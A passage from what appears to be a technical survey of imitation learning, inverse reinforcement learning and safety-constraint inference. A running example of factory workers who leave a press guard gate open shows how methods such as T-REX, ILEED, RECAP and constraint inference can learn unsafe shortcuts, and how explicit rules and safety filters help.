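One way to add information is to rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which takes a list of demonstrations ordered from worst to best. It needs only images, not actions. A neural network gives each image a reward, and a clip's score *R* is the sum of the rewards of its images. Engineers train the network on pairs of clips so that this formula gives a high probability to the order in the list:

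*P*(clip 2 is better than clip 1) = exp(*R*₂) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

T-REX then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that maximizes the learned reward. Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods fit a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, so the resulting policy does about as well as the demonstrators. T-REX instead learns its reward from what distinguishes the better clips from the worse ones, and a policy can score higher on that reward than any demonstrator did.

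T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games when it learned from demonstrations by partly trained programs. It averaged 221 points in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but it scored nothing in Hero. Its largest gain was in Q\*bert, where it scored 32,346 points against a best demonstration of 800 by repeatedly making an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. A robot that learns to outdo its demonstrators might likewise find shortcuts that no worker took.

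T-REX tolerates mistakes in the ranking if they are random. With a simulated hopping robot, it still worked fairly well when about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When Brown and colleagues paid people online to compare clips, between 63% and 88% of the pairs were ranked correctly, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

A factory can most easily rank its workers by output, because it already counts parts. That ranking puts the worker who never closes the gate first and the one who always closes it last. This is the reverse of the safe order, so tolerance of random ranking mistakes doesn't help. The network might learn to reward finished parts or an open gate, since the two always go together in this footage, and in either case the robot leaves the gate open.

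A safety officer would rank the same clips in the opposite order. That ranking would be better, but the careful workers are also the slow ones, so the network could learn to reward slowness. Similarly, in Pong, T-REX ended up favoring longer games. The officer could prevent this by including some clips of slow work with the gate open.

Brown and colleagues also ranked a learning program's attempts by date, assuming it had improved with practice. This worked nearly as well as true rankings on most of the simulated robot tasks. New workers at the press pick up the shortcut from their colleagues, so ranking their demonstrations by date would also rate the shortcut highest.

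D-REX, the method in Brown, Goo and Niekum's paper, needs no human rankings. Engineers train a policy to imitate the demonstrators, then run it with increasing amounts of random noise. D-REX ranks runs with more noise below runs with less, and T-REX learns a reward from this ranking. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks. It assumes that noise makes behaviour worse, which is reasonable if most of the behaviour is already right.

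Suppose a cloned policy leaves the gate open in 80% of cycles, and engineers replace a share *ε* of its choices with coin tosses. The policy then leaves the gate open with probability 0.8(1 − *ε*) + 0.5*ε*, which falls from 80% to 50% as *ε* rises from 0 to 1. The noisiest runs contain the most closed gates, so D-REX would infer that closing the gate is bad. If the workers had left it open in only 20% of cycles, D-REX would have correctly inferred that leaving it open is bad.

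The result could also reverse if the engineers added noise to the arm's raw movements, as Brown and colleagues did with their simulated robots. A flailing arm would rarely close a gate, so if the gate starts each cycle open, closed gates would be most common in the runs with the least noise, and D-REX would reward them. What the robot learns about the gate would then depend on where the engineers put the noise, not on how dangerous the press is.

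Later methods combine rankings with other data. Sikchi and colleagues' 2023 ranking game learns a reward and a policy together from expert demonstrations and preferences. But Kim and colleagues point out that ranking methods typically still rely on explicit comparisons. These are hard to make when demonstrators are good at different things.

### Estimating each worker's expertise

A learner can also try to estimate how good each worker is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed a method called ILEED, which needs the demonstrations and a record of who made each one. It assumes that there is one best policy, *q*, and that each worker *i* follows it some of the time and otherwise acts at random:

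*π*ᵢ(*a* | *s*) = *ρ*ᵢ(*s*) · *q*(*a* | *s*) + (1 − *ρ*ᵢ(*s*)) / (number of possible actions)

The expertise *ρ*ᵢ(*s*) lies between 0 and 1 and can vary by situation, so one worker can be best at seating blanks and another at clearing jams. ILEED jointly estimates the policy and expertise values that make the recordings most probable.

ILEED can recover real differences in skill. It correctly ranked five groups of chess players by strength, using endgames from a database of about 10 million online games and no information about the rules. Beliaev and colleagues also tested it on 300 demonstrations by six people who steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of good, middling and poor operators, ILEED's policy succeeded in 66.4% of attempts on average, compared with 61.6% for a strong form of direct copying. With all 300 demonstrations, both methods succeeded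 in 78% of attempts.

ILEED's weakness is that it assumes errors are random. A worker who chose at random would leave the gate open in half of the cycles, so ILEED can't model a worker who leaves it open in 80% of cycles as a poor imitator of one who closes it. It can explain this worker only if the best policy is usually to leave the gate open. If the best policy is always to leave it open, the worker's expertise is 0.6, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A careful colleague who closes the gate in 90% of cycles then gets an expertise of zero, which means ILEED treats that colleague's choices as random.

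Two workers who take the shortcut are enough to make ILEED learn it instead of a careful worker's behavior. Treating a worker's choices as coin tosses lowers the log-probability of the recording by 0.37 per cycle for the careful worker and by 0.19 for one who leaves the gate open in 80% of cycles. ILEED applies this treatment to whichever side lowers the log-probability less. With equal amounts of footage from each worker, it therefore follows the careful worker over one such colleague but not over two, whose combined reduction of 0.39 is slightly larger than 0.37.

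Beliaev and Pedarsani extended the idea from policies to rewards in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024). For learning policies, LEOS-IL, introduced by Pan, Lu and colleagues in *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), has surpassed ILEED. It assumes that bad behaviour also follows a pattern, with every demonstrator mixing the same good policy and the same bad policy in different proportions. LEOS-IL trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action and uses these predictions to infer which of the two policies the action came from. It then trains a policy in simulation to favour the good actions.

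In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, the demonstrations mixed actions from a fully trained program and a partly trained one. LEOS-IL scored 6,085, compared with 1,428 for ILEED. It still scored 5,932 when 90% of the data came from the partly trained program. The method assumes exactly this kind of mixture, so real workers would probably be harder to learn from.

LEOS-IL could cope with most workers taking the shortcut, provided that the workers differ. If all of them leave the gate open in 80% of cycles, the state of the gate doesn't help identify who made a recording. Pan and colleagues found that the first stage of the method became much less precise when all the demonstrators had similar, low expertise, although later training corrected most of the mistakes.

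The method also can't identify which of the two patterns is the good one, because the data look the same if the labels are swapped. An expert therefore has to check a few actions, though one check worked about as well as five. As with DAgger, what the robot learns at the press depends on which expert the engineers ask. If the main difference between the workers has nothing to do with the gate, the two patterns could instead be left-handed and right-handed work.

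### Learning from failed attempts

Failed attempts show a learner what to avoid. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson published a method for using them in 2016, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, explains. Its inputs are demonstrations that somebody has labelled as successes or failures, and a list of features that engineers have chosen, such as how often the gate is open. The method looks for a policy whose average features match those of the successes and differ from those of the failures. To do this, it adds the following terms to the quantity that an ordinary maximum-entropy method maximises:

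*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ − (*λ*/2)(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₖ²)

Here each *z* is the difference between the failures and the policy on one feature, each *w* is the weight on that difference, and the *λ* term keeps the weights from growing too large.

Suppose that five of the 100 cycles at the press end in a jam and that the gate is open in four of those five. The gate is then open in 80% of failures and 80% of successes (76 out of 95), so the learner has no reason to avoid an open gate. It matches the successes and leaves the gate open in about 80% of cycles. If a safety officer instead labels every cycle with an open gate as a failure, the learner has 20 successes with the gate closed and 80 failures with it open, and it learns to close the gate. The method can therefore teach the learner to avoid a shortcut that most workers take, but only if the person labelling the cycles already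 objects to it.

Later work replaced the hand-picked features with neural networks. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a deep version that learns from expert demonstrations and failures separately. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies to language models and defines a failure as a case where the learned reward is uncertain or contradicts a known label, such as whether a text is toxic. Training concentrates on those cases. This corrects the reward model's mistakes, but not people's shared mistakes if the labels contain them.

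### Labelling good and bad experience

Some newer robots learn from their own successes and failures as well as people's. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a VLA with a method called RECAP. The training data combine demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by people who take over the controls when something goes wrong.

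In RECAP, people label each attempt as a success or a failure. The robot gets a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. A second network learns to predict the total reward still to come, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. An action's *advantage* is how much better things went after it than this network had predicted. RECAP trains the policy on both good and bad actions, and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input for each one. When the robot is working, engineers set this input to "positive".

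RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. RECAP handles individual slips well. Fumbling a blank slows the task no matter who does it, so RECAP tends to label the fumble as negative.

For the same reason, it rewards a shortcut that saves time, as the workers' bonus does. At ten steps a second, a press cycle lasts 90 steps with the gate open and 120 with it closed. When the gate is open in 80% of cycles, the second network predicts an average of 96 steps at the start of a cycle, so leaving the gate open has an advantage of +6 and closing it has an advantage of −24. Engineers choose how large an advantage counts as positive, but any threshold between −24 and +6 labels the open gate as good and the closed gate as bad.

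RECAP also labels every human correction as positive, which Amin and colleagues consider reasonable if experts always make good corrections. An operator who repositions a badly placed blank but leaves the gate open would teach the robot to leave the gate open too.

But the method can remove a bad habit if the definition of success rules it out. In one test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up, which the original policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. If engineers counted every press cycle with an open gate as a failure, the robot could plausibly learn to close the gate just as reliably. To do this, the engineers would need to know about the rule and check the gate in every cycle, perhaps with a sensor.

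### Declaring how far each worker falls short

In Kim and colleagues' method, someone specifies a suboptimality level *ε* for each demonstrator, which is the most that person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible score. The method does not assume a particular pattern of errors.

The method summarises the behaviour of demonstrator *k* as *d*ₖ(*s*, *a*), the share of time the demonstrator spends taking action *a* in state *s*, with later steps counting for less. The score of any behaviour *d* under a reward function *r* is the sum of *r*(*s*, *a*) · *d*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions. The rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, which gives the levels a fixed scale. A reward function is compatible with demonstrator *k* if no possible behaviour *d* beats the demonstrator by more than the declared level:

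Σ *r*(*s*, *a*) · *d*(*s*, *a*) − Σ *r*(*s*, *a*) · *d*ₖ(*s*, *a*) ≤ *ε*ₖ

This constraint is linear in *r*, like Ng and Russell's inequalities. The learner keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every demonstrator's constraints, so adding a demonstrator can rule out reward functions but cannot restore any.

The number of workers doesn't matter here, because forty workers with the same behaviour and the same level produce the same constraint forty times. It does matter in the ranking methods, even when every comparison is true. Kim and colleagues prove this with an example. Adapted to the press, it has one worker who always closes the gate, two who almost always leave it open and a fourth who ruins every blank. The ranking correctly puts each of the first three above the fourth and doesn't compare them with each other. If rewards have to add up to 1, a T-REX-style learner gives the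 entire reward to the open gate, because two comparisons favour it and only one favours the closed gate. Kim and colleagues also prove that a large enough group of bad demonstrators can mislead maximum-entropy IRL, a close relative of the Boltzmann model, even if the learner is given accurate information about how bad they are.

### When the constraints recover the right reward

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees that limit how far the ideal behaviour, *d*\*, could fall short under any of the remaining reward functions. Both require that no declared level is so low that it rules out a correct reward function.

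The first guarantee is useful when some demonstrator, or some blend of several, is close to ideal. The shortfall is at most the blend's distance from the ideal behaviour plus the blend's average declared level. The distance is the sum of the differences in how often each action occurs. If closing the gate is ideal, a worker who closes it in 98% of cycles is at a distance of 0.04. With a declared level of 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.06. For the worker in the original recording, the distance alone is 1.6, so the guarantee provides no information, because a shortfall can never exceed 1.

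The second guarantee limits the shortfall to *δ* without needing a near-ideal demonstrator. It holds if every reward function that would exceed that limit is ruled out by at least one demonstrator. For a demonstrator to rule one out, their true shortfall under some correct reward function must be within *δ* of the declared level, and switching from that function to the wrong one must raise the ideal behaviour's score by more than it raises the demonstrator's. Under the wrong function, the demonstrator would then fall short by more than the declared level, which the constraint forbids. In practice, the guarantee needs demonstrators with different strengths and accurately declared levels.

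A test on a 20-by-20 grid illustrates both cases. The grid had 20 portals that offered quicker routes to a goal, and the demonstrators knew different sets of them. In one setup, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth knew them all. Going from one demonstrator to 20 cut the shortfall from 0.428 to 0.002 with Kim and colleagues' method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with a maximum-entropy method. In the other setup, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The shortfall then fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with Kim and colleagues' method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the maximum-entropy method.

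The second result is encouraging for workplaces because one demonstrator who got it right was enough, even though the other 19 made the same mistake at every portal. This depended on everyone's declared level being acceptable.

The researchers found a similar pattern with a small language model that had to choose among five arithmetic tools. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The learned score was higher for the correct answer than for one with a wrong tool in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing. But the new method also had a baseline answer to improve on, which had "unknown" in place of every tool and so gave a strong hint about which behaviour was bad.

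### The declared level at the press

The press offers only one choice, so workers can't make up for one another's gaps as the demonstrators on the grid did. The second guarantee can't apply to it. Let the reward for an open gate be *x* and the reward for a closed gate 1 − *x*. The recorded worker's score is 0.8*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*), and the best possible score is whichever of *x* and 1 − *x* is larger. For a declared level of *ε*, this gives two conditions:

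0.4*x* − 0.2 ≤ *ε*, if leaving the gate open is better

0.8 − 1.6*x* ≤ *ε*, if closing it is better

With *ε* = 0.1, *x* can be anywhere from 0.4375 to 0.75. Rewards below 0.5 favour closing the gate and rewards above 0.5 favour leaving it open, so the preferred action is undecided. Other levels give other ranges:

| Declared level | Possible reward for an open gate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only |
| 0.1 | 0.4375 to 0.75 |
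| 0.2 | 0.375 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1875 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 1 |

If only the closed gate has value, *x* is 0, and admitting that reward requires a level of 0.8. At that level, the recording rules out no rewards. At levels between 0.2 and 0.8, it rules out only rewards that favour closing the gate.

The learner still has to choose one reward from the range. Kim and colleagues suggest the one that gives the demonstrators the largest lead over a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse, which can be a random policy if there is no natural baseline. A random policy leaves the gate open in 50% of cycles, and the worker leaves it open in 80%. With this baseline and a level of 0.1, the learner picks the highest possible value, 0.75, and the robot always leaves the gate open. With the same recording and level but a baseline policy that never closes the gate, the learner picks 0.4375, and the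 robot always closes it.

If one careful worker always closes the gate and has a declared level of 0, *x* can't exceed 0.5, so closing the gate is at least as good as leaving it open, however many colleagues leave it open. But a factory that set the levels by output would get the opposite result. The careful worker makes 300 of a possible 400 parts an hour, a shortfall of 25%, so their level would be 0.25. A worker who never closes the gate would get a level of 0. With both workers, *x* must be between 0.5 and 0.625, so leaving the gate open is at least as good as closing it.

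When nobody knows the levels, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild ones and gradually tightening them while checking the learned reward's performance in validation. If the validation counts finished parts, it will probably favour the shortcut as well. They also propose an optional penalty on actions no demonstrator took, to stop the learner from rewarding behaviour it has never seen. If nobody in a workshop ever closes the gate, that penalty would count against closing it.

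## Learning safety rules from people who break them

Even if a robot's reward function includes the press worker's dislike of an open gate, the robot will leave the gate open when the reward for speed is large enough. A constraint prevents this because it must hold no matter how much reward the robot would gain by breaking it. Engineers can write constraints themselves or infer them from demonstrations, but inferring them is difficult when the demonstrator breaks the rule in 80 of 100 cycles.

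### How a constraint differs from a low reward

Let *J*ᵣ(*π*) be the reward that a policy *π* can expect to collect, and let *J*꜀(*π*) be its expected cost, which at the press is the share of strokes with the gate open. If engineers treat an open gate as a low reward, they choose a penalty *λ* and the robot looks for the policy with the largest value of

*J*ᵣ(*π*) − *λ* · *J*꜀(*π*)

If they treat it as a constraint, the robot maximises *J*ᵣ(*π*) alone, but only among policies that satisfy

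*J*꜀(*π*) ≤ *β*

With *β* = 0, only policies that always close the gate satisfy the constraint. Doubling the reward for finished parts can change which policy scores best under the penalty, but the constraint still forbids the same policies.

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, point out that it is hard to tell from people's behaviour whether they are obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. Most methods for inferring constraints, known as inverse constrained reinforcement learning, therefore treat the task reward as known. If demonstrators never do something that would have earned them more reward, the learner presumes that a rule forbids it. At the press, someone who earns a bonus for output and still closes the gate every time presumably has a reason other than the bonus.

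### Finding the rule that best explains the recordings

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a method. It starts from a model of the task without the unknown rule and a known reward *R*(*ξ*) for each complete run *ξ*, such as one press cycle. As in the Boltzmann model, better runs are more probable:

*P*(*ξ*) = exp(*R*(*ξ*)) / *Z*

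Here *Z* is the sum of exp(*R*) over all possible runs. A constraint *C* deletes the runs that break it, which leaves a smaller sum, *Z*(*C*). The probability of *N* recorded runs is then

exp(*R*(*ξ*₁) + … + *R*(*ξ*ₙ)) / *Z*(*C*)ᴺ

if none of them breaks *C*, and zero if any of them does. The top line is the same for every constraint, so the best constraint is the one that makes *Z*(*C*) smallest without deleting a recorded run. In other words, it forbids whatever the model most expected to see and nobody did.

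Searching every combination of rules would take too long, so the method adds simple rules one at a time. Each rule forbids one state, one action or one feature of the surroundings. At each step, the method adds the rule that forbids the behaviour with the highest total predicted probability, then recalculates the probabilities. It stops when another rule would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded behaviour. Scobee and Sastry measure this match by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. In their main examples, a rule had to reduce the divergence by more than 0.1.

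Suppose a careful worker closes the gate in all 100 cycles, even though leaving it open would earn a bonus of 2 units. Without a rule, the model predicts an open gate in 88% of cycles, so the probability of 100 closed gates is less than 1 in 10⁹². With a rule against open gates, that probability is 1, so the method adds the rule.

Scobee and Sastry also applied the method to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They used earlier recordings without the obstacle to estimate how people normally cross the space. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three squares outside the obstacle as forbidden. In a simulated grid, it missed a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and people would rarely have moved that way even without the rule. Similarly, if the known reward at the press already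 included a heavy penalty for risking a hand, the method might find no rule about the gate. The robot would then have only the penalty, which a deployer's reward for output could outweigh.

### One open gate is enough to lose the rule

The worker in the original recording left the gate open in 80 cycles. A rule against open gates gives that recording a probability of zero, so the method can't select that rule. One open gate in 10,000 cycles would have the same effect.

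Scobee and Sastry state this requirement plainly and suggest relaxing it in later work. Until then, somebody has to remove the runs that break the rule before the method starts, which for the gate requires already knowing the rule.

The result is worse in a workshop where nobody ever closes the gate, because closing it is then the action missing from the recordings. With the same bonus, the model predicts a closed gate in 12% of cycles. Forbidding closed gates improves the match by 0.127, above the cut-off of 0.1, so the robot would learn that it must not close the gate.

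*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) lists the ability to work with suboptimal demonstrations as an advantage of this likelihood approach. But "suboptimal" there refers to demonstrators who earn less than they could, such as a slow worker who obeys the rules. The press worker has the opposite fault of earning more than the rules allow.

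### Rules that hold on average

A soft constraint allows some violations. Gaurav and colleagues' version limits the average across runs, so under a rule such as "use no more than three units of energy", a robot can exceed three units on some runs if its average does not. This is useful when sensors are noisy or demonstrators occasionally slip. Their method alternates between finding the best policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint to penalize the policies found so far more heavily, while keeping the demonstrators' average penalty within the limit *β*.

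They prove that under certain conditions an idealised form of this procedure ends with the demonstrators' behaviour. For the press worker, that means leaving the gate open in 80% of cycles. Choosing a stricter *β* in advance doesn't help. With *β* = 0.1, the worker's average cost must be at most 0.1, so the cost assigned to an open stroke can be at most 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. A robot held to the same limit can then leave the gate open in 80% of cycles, the same rate that direct copying would have produced with much less work.

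*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) instead gives each rule a penalty and subtracts it from the known reward. If the known reward is the bonus of 2 and the worker's log-odds of leaving the gate open are 1.39, the penalty must be 0.61, the same figure that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) gives once it allows for the bonus. The method does detect that something deters the worker. But a penalty of 0.61 has the same effect as a small reward for shutting the gate, so a robot that gets 2 for speed will leave it open every time.

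The result also depends on the learner's model including the worker's bonus for speed. If the model leaves it out, only a penalty of 1.39 for closing the gate can account for the gate usually being open, since penalties can't be negative.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user ask for a constraint at least as strict as the true one with, say, 95% confidence. The method also reports when there are too few demonstrations to reach that level. This is valuable if the experts obey the rule, but recording ten thousand more factory cycles with the gate open would not help a robot learn to keep it closed.

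Comparing workers with different aims may help a little. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) separates the constraints that experts share from their individual preferences. At the press, this could keep the robot from mistaking one worker's dislike of heavy blanks for a rule. It might not help with the gate, since most of these workers share the habit of leaving it open.

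### Working out a group's norms

Research on norms addresses the slightly different question of how a newcomer to a group can learn what its members expect of each other. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, propose watching what people do, working out their goal, and listing the other ways they could have reached it. Steps that people could have taken but always avoid may be prohibited, and steps they always take may be obligatory.

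In the basic version, a single violation permanently removes a norm from the list. An extended version counts the evidence for and against each prohibition and keeps it if the ratio of for to against is above a chosen threshold. The press worker ran the press with the gate open in 80 cycles and closed in 20, so the ratio for the real rule, which prohibits running with the gate open, is 0.25. The ratio for the opposite rule, which prohibits running with the gate closed, is 4. Any threshold low enough to keep the real rule therefore also keeps the opposite one.

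Oren and Meneguzzi recognise that a rational agent may break a norm if it gains more than it loses by doing so, and they say their method would need to take such losses into account.

The learner in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) takes people's interests into account by assuming that members of a group pursue their own desires but mostly comply with shared norms. When somebody gives up an apple they could have eaten, the learner raises the probability of a norm against taking it, and when somebody takes the apple, it lowers that probability. In simulations, newcomers learned rules about harvesting apples and cleaning a river from experienced agents that already believed in the rules.

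The assumption of widespread compliance matters a great deal at the press. Compare three explanations of the 80 open gates and 20 closed ones:

| Explanation | Expected share of open gates | Log-probability of the recording |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, only the bonus | 88% | −52.7 |
| A rule that workers follow 95% of the time | 5% | −240.7 |
| Something that makes workers close the gate 20% of the time | 80% | −50.0 |

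A learner that includes only the top two explanations will assign almost all the probability to there being no rule. If it also includes the third, that explanation will come out about 14 times as probable as the bonus alone. But the "something" could be a safety rule that most people ignore, a fear of injury, or a wish to keep output down so that managers don't raise the target.

Oldenburg and Tan also show that a norm can sustain itself, because each agent that follows it gives newcomers more evidence that it exists. The neglect of a rule could presumably persist in the same way. If a robot learns to ignore the gate and engineers train the next robot partly on its logs, those logs add thousands of examples of the gate being left open. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a system that infers unstated norms from robots' past operation logs, treating the logged behaviour as good examples and altered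 copies of it as bad ones. If an altered copy showed the robot closing the gate, the system would treat it as a bad example.

### Telling a dead rule from one that people ignore

Two factories could produce identical footage of open gates even if one had abandoned the rule years ago and the other still considered it essential. Compliance rates alone cannot distinguish these factories. They differ in how people respond to violations and what they say about them.

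Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 Americans about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops litter. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after seeing somebody break it, but more likely again if an onlooker then asked the person to return the tray or pick up the litter.

A supervisor's objection could do the same for the gate. Suppose supervisors object to 10% of the open gates they see if the rule is still in force, and to 1% if it is not. One objection multiplies the odds that the rule is in force by 10. A supervisor who walks past an open gate without objecting lowers those odds by only about 9% (0.9/0.99 ≈ 0.91), so it takes about 24 silent passes to cancel one objection. A few clear objections could therefore be enough for a learner to recover a rule that people mostly ignore.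 But the learner has to know roughly how often supervisors object, and line leaders like those at Bernstein's phone factory, who pretended not to see deviations, would make objections rarer.

The robot also has to recognise when people are objecting. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that a sanction shows everyone who hears of it what the group expects, but that people rely on learned conventions to tell whether a reaction signals approval or disapproval. When the phone factory's operators laughed at a visitor who asked them not to teach a newcomer bad habits, the laughter probably reinforced the habits. The robot could easily mistake that laughter for agreement with the visitor, especially in footage without sound.

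A written record would be easier to use. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) studies simulated agents that share information about who disapproved of whose behaviour, and suggests that self-driving cars could share something like a common database. A factory's log of safety warnings might give robots similar information, if supervisors fill it in honestly.

The simplest approach is to ask. Oren and Meneguzzi's review covers methods in which a newcomer asks others for the rules or is simply told them. A safety officer could explain in a minute that the gate stops flying fragments. A notice on the wall is weaker evidence, since notices often stay up after their rules no longer apply, and the workers who cut the fingertips off their gloves thought that rule was only for show. If the notice, the warnings and the explanation are all consistent, the rule is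 probably still in force, even at 20% compliance. This evidence doesn't settle whether the rule binds the company that deploys the robot.

### Two methods from 2026 that need obedient demonstrators

Constraint inference has improved considerably since 2019, but mainly for demonstrators who obey the rules. Neither method below accounts for demonstrators who break the constraint it is meant to learn.

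*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that is given the task reward but does not produce explicit safety rules. A neural network estimates how closely each situation resembles the demonstrations. In unfamiliar situations, SafeQIL adds a penalty and limits the predicted reward to that of a similar demonstrated situation, so the robot has little incentive to seek high rewards there.

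The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated driving and pushing tasks, all without a violation. SafeQIL incurred 30% to 92% less in penalties for violations than an ordinary reinforcement learner that ignored safety. It never matched the human demonstrators' zero, and on two tasks its average reward was negative, so it wasn't doing much of the job either. If the press worker supplied the demonstrations, SafeQIL would treat running the press with the gate open as familiar and therefore safe.

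Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, present a method that learns safety rules without anyone demonstrating dangerous behaviour. It uses an expert's demonstrations to learn how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. It then alters the expert's actions slightly, predicts the results, and keeps the altered runs predicted to earn more reward than the expert's. If the expert was doing as well as the rules allow, those runs must break a rule, so the method trains a network to mark them as forbidden. It also uses the mathematical conditions that the best behaviour under a constraint must satisfy.

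In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the forbidden areas the method inferred and the real ones averaged 0.707 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method, ICSDICE. On five simulated robot-control tasks, the method had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also learned from 200,000 steps of other, possibly unsafe behaviour.

The method would work well for a press worker who always closed the gate, because an imagined cycle with the gate open would be three seconds faster and the method would mark it as forbidden. For a worker who never closed the gate, the imagined alternative would be slower, so the method would learn nothing about the gate. The worker in the original recording would provide contradictory evidence. The 20 cycles with the gate closed imply that leaving it open is forbidden, but the method assumes the worker is an expert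 who obeys every rule, so the 80 cycles with the gate open imply that leaving it open is allowed.

### Supplying the rule from outside

Engineers who already know a safety rule can store it separately from what the robot learned, rather than inferring it from people who break it. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) keeps safety constraints in an explicit collection and selects the relevant ones before the robot plans a task, so the same rule can apply to many tasks. A separate checking model proposes corrections to unsafe plans and adds missing constraints.

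Other systems apply rules while the robot is moving. *From Words to Safety* (2025) converts a spoken or written instruction into a structured rule, uses cameras to locate the objects it mentions, and adjusts the robot's movements to comply. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) infers suitable rules from the scene, so a user doesn't have to supply them. Such a system might recognise a guard gate and infer that it should be closed, regardless of what these workers did, but it might also fail to recognise the gate.

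The part that adjusts movements is called a safety filter. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, use a common type. Let *a* be the movement that the policy proposes and *h* the safety margin, such as the distance between the robot's hand and an obstacle. The filter chooses the movement *ã* that makes

½ ‖*ã* − *a*‖²

as small as possible, subject to

(rate of change of *h*) + *α*(*h*) ≥ 0

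The function *α* falls to zero as the margin does. The robot can therefore approach an obstacle quickly from far away, but must slow down as it gets closer and stop approaching when the margin reaches zero. If a proposed movement already satisfies the condition, the filter doesn't change it.

The filter for the gate can be simpler, because it only has to block the start command until a sensor detects that the gate is closed. How often the workers closed the gate then no longer affects safety, but it still affects whether the robot can do the job.

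### What happens after a filter intervenes

A robot that copied a shortcut may not have learned what to do when a filter blocks that shortcut. At the press, its arm moves to the start button with the gate open, and the filter blocks the command. No recording covers this situation, so the robot may well keep pressing the button.

Huang and colleagues studied this problem on a real robot arm. They trained two vision-language-action models (VLAs), π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer. An obstacle then blocked the direct path. Each policy learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 more of a particular kind, then attempted each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a safe success if the robot finished the task without a collision.

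| Additional demonstrations | Safety filter | Attempts without a collision | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | No | 0% | 0% |
| Direct path only | Yes | 100% | 5% to 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | Yes | 100% | 65% to 75% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | Yes | 100% | 75% to 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but a robot trained on ordinary demonstrations then usually failed to finish the task. For π0.5 on the sponge task, the filter reduced the share of attempts that finished, safely or not, from 30% to 5%. More varied demonstrations largely solved this problem, and variety mattered more than quantity. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still completed the sponge task safely in at least half of its attempts.

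Varied demonstrations did not make the filter unnecessary. Without it, π0.5 policies trained on the varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of attempts at the sponge task, and those trained on ways around an obstacle did so in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

The press worker closed the gate only 20 times, which was too few to teach a learner the rule. But once the filter enforces the rule, those examples are useful because they show the robot how to close the gate and carry on. Someone should probably also demonstrate moving back from the start button to the gate handle, since the worker had no reason to do that. A workshop where nobody closes the gate can't provide either kind of example.

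### Checking a copied movement before making it

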